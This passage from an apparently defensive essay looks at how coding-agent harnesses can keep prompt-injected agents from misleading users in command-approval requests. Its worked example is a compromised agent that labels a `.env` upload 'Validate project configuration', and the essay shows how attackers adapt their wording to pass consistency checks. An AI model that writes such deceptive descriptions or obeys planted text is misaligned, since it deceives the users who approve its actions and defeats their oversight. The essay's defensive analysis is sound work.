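The harness could give a second model only the command and have it write the description. The closest published basis is what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call context minimization, which means removing text from a model's context once it is no longer needed. In their example of a chatbot for medication leaflets, a model finds the relevant passages, and the patient's question is removed before the summary is written, so nothing in the question can steer the writing. The second model would likewise never read the file where the upload was called "validation".

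Such a model could describe far more commands than fixed rules can. Weng's rule-based prototype labeled most ordinary commands uninspectable because it had no information about the tools, but a language model was probably trained on their manuals. However, the model has no equivalent of "uninspectable" unless its instructions provide one, so it may describe a command confidently and wrongly. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens with commands from compromised agents.

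An attacker can still influence the second model through the command, which can contain comments, file names, web addresses and long quoted text. In the Checkmarx demonstration, the reassuring security report was inside the command field, so a second model would have read it too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a quarantined model without tools is still open to injection and can produce output the attacker controls. That is normally a limited problem, but here the output is the explanation the user relies on when deciding whether to approve the command.

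The harness could restrict the separate component's output to a few fields, such as the files read, the destination and whether anything gets deleted. An attacker could still cause a wrong entry but couldn't write a reassuring paragraph.

Giving the second model more to read would make it more accurate but also easier to attack. For example, to describe `python3 setup.py`, it would need to read the script, which may contain planted text addressed to any model that reads it.

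The second model also can't know the purpose of the upload. It can tell from the command that a settings file is leaving the machine, but if asked why, it has to guess. If the address contains the word "validator", it will probably guess validation, and the user would then see the attacker's explanation from a source that looks independent.

Giving the second model the user's own messages would help. It could then write "You asked for a bug fix, and none of your messages mention an upload," which is more useful than a guessed purpose and which the user can check. But if the user has pasted in an attacker's text, as the employee did in Anthropic's internal exercise, the second model will read that text as the user's own request.

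### Comparing the description with the command

The agent could also keep writing the explanation while a separate component checks it against the command. The user would still see the agent's own account, which helps expose honest mistakes. The component would flag an explanation such as "Check configuration file for errors" if the command uploads the file without checking it.

"Validate project configuration" is harder to judge, because uploading a file to a validation service is one way to validate it. A check that looks only for contradictions might accept this description. A stricter check would list the important facts in the command, such as the file and the outside address, and flag any description that left one out. But software that can list those facts can also show them to the user directly, so the check mainly adds a warning about the agent.

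Honest descriptions can also fail the check, because short descriptions leave out a lot. The more often they fail, the weaker the warning is as evidence of harm. In a hypothetical case where 90% of attacks and 30% of safe requests fail, a failure triples the odds of harm, which raises a 1 in 500 chance to about 1 in 167.

Attackers would adapt by writing explanations like "Sends `.env` to the team's validation service", which passes because it mentions both the file and the upload. The only false part is the claim that the service belongs to the team, and the harness can't check that from the command. The check still helps, because the user now reads about an upload instead of a search for errors. But once attackers adapt, a pass is almost no evidence that the command is safe, and a green "description verified" label could make the user less careful. The harness should therefore show only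 failures.

Checkmarx's advice to write the description last and check it against the operation is a version of this approach. Writing it last does little good if a compromised agent still writes it, so the description needs either a separate author or a check against the operation.

Checkmarx also suggests checking commands against lists of permitted ones and scanning for known attack patterns. It warns that such checks may block legitimate work, that attackers will learn to get around them, and that a check built on a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection. It advises against relying on these checks alone.

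It also recommends limiting the length of requests, since very long ones are rarely useful, though it says this isn't a substantial defense by itself. Agents that need long commands could use operating-system interfaces that keep a command separate from its arguments, and split the work into several smaller requests. Each request would be easier to read, but the user would have more to answer.

Checkmarx thinks sandboxing might be the best solution but doubts that a properly sandboxed coding agent would still be useful. Codex's default sandbox suggests this doubt is too pessimistic.

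### OWASP's warning about trust in agents

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025) includes a risk called Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes it as using people's excessive trust in agents to manipulate them or extract sensitive data. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes among the methods "fake explainability" that leads people to approve unsafe actions. A false description in an approval request fits that method well.

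PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* lists defenses against this risk:

- explicit confirmation by a person
- logs that nobody can alter
- records of where content came from
- detection of actions that depart from the plan
- visual cues that set high-impact actions apart

PointGuard sells several of these, and a false explanation targets the explicit confirmation step. The records of origin and the comparison with a plan are more promising because neither depends on what the agent writes.

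Logs would be more useful if they recorded the text the user saw and who wrote each line. Otherwise, as the security training provider SecureFlag points out, the user's approval hides the agent's part in the decision.

### The settings-file request, line by line

Here is what the user might see if one harness combined these designs with a trusted renderer. The wording is illustrative, and no existing product shows all of it.

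| Line in the request | Author | Could planted text change it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sends `.env` (may contain passwords) to an outside address", with the address and the full command | Trusted renderer | No, as long as the renderer can read the command |
| "You asked: fix the bug" | The user | Not unless the user pasted it in |
| "Plan: find the cause, edit the code, run the tests" | Planner, before it read any project files | No |
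| "This upload is not in the plan" | Harness, by comparing the call with the plan | No |
| "Copies a settings file to a website" | Second model, which saw only the command | Yes, through text inside the command |
| "The agent's description does not mention the upload" | Consistency check | Yes, if the agent writes a fuller description |
| "Validate project configuration" (untrusted, from the agent) | The agent | Yes |
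| "Allow once" or "Refuse" | The harness's developers | No |

Eight lines are too many for someone who answers dozens of requests a day. The harness could drop the second model's line whenever the renderer can parse the command, and hide the agent's line until the user expands it. The first and fourth lines would be enough for most people to refuse.

The request would look different if the user had asked the agent to fix the bug and then validate the settings with the team's usual service. The planner would have included the upload, along with a step to look up the service's address in the project's documentation. An attacker who had changed the address there wouldn't need to mislead the agent about anything else. The harness would correctly show that the upload was in the plan and that the user had asked for it. Only a system that tracks values as CaMeL does could add a warning, such as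 "This address comes from a project file, not from you." The user would then have to ask a colleague whether the address was right.
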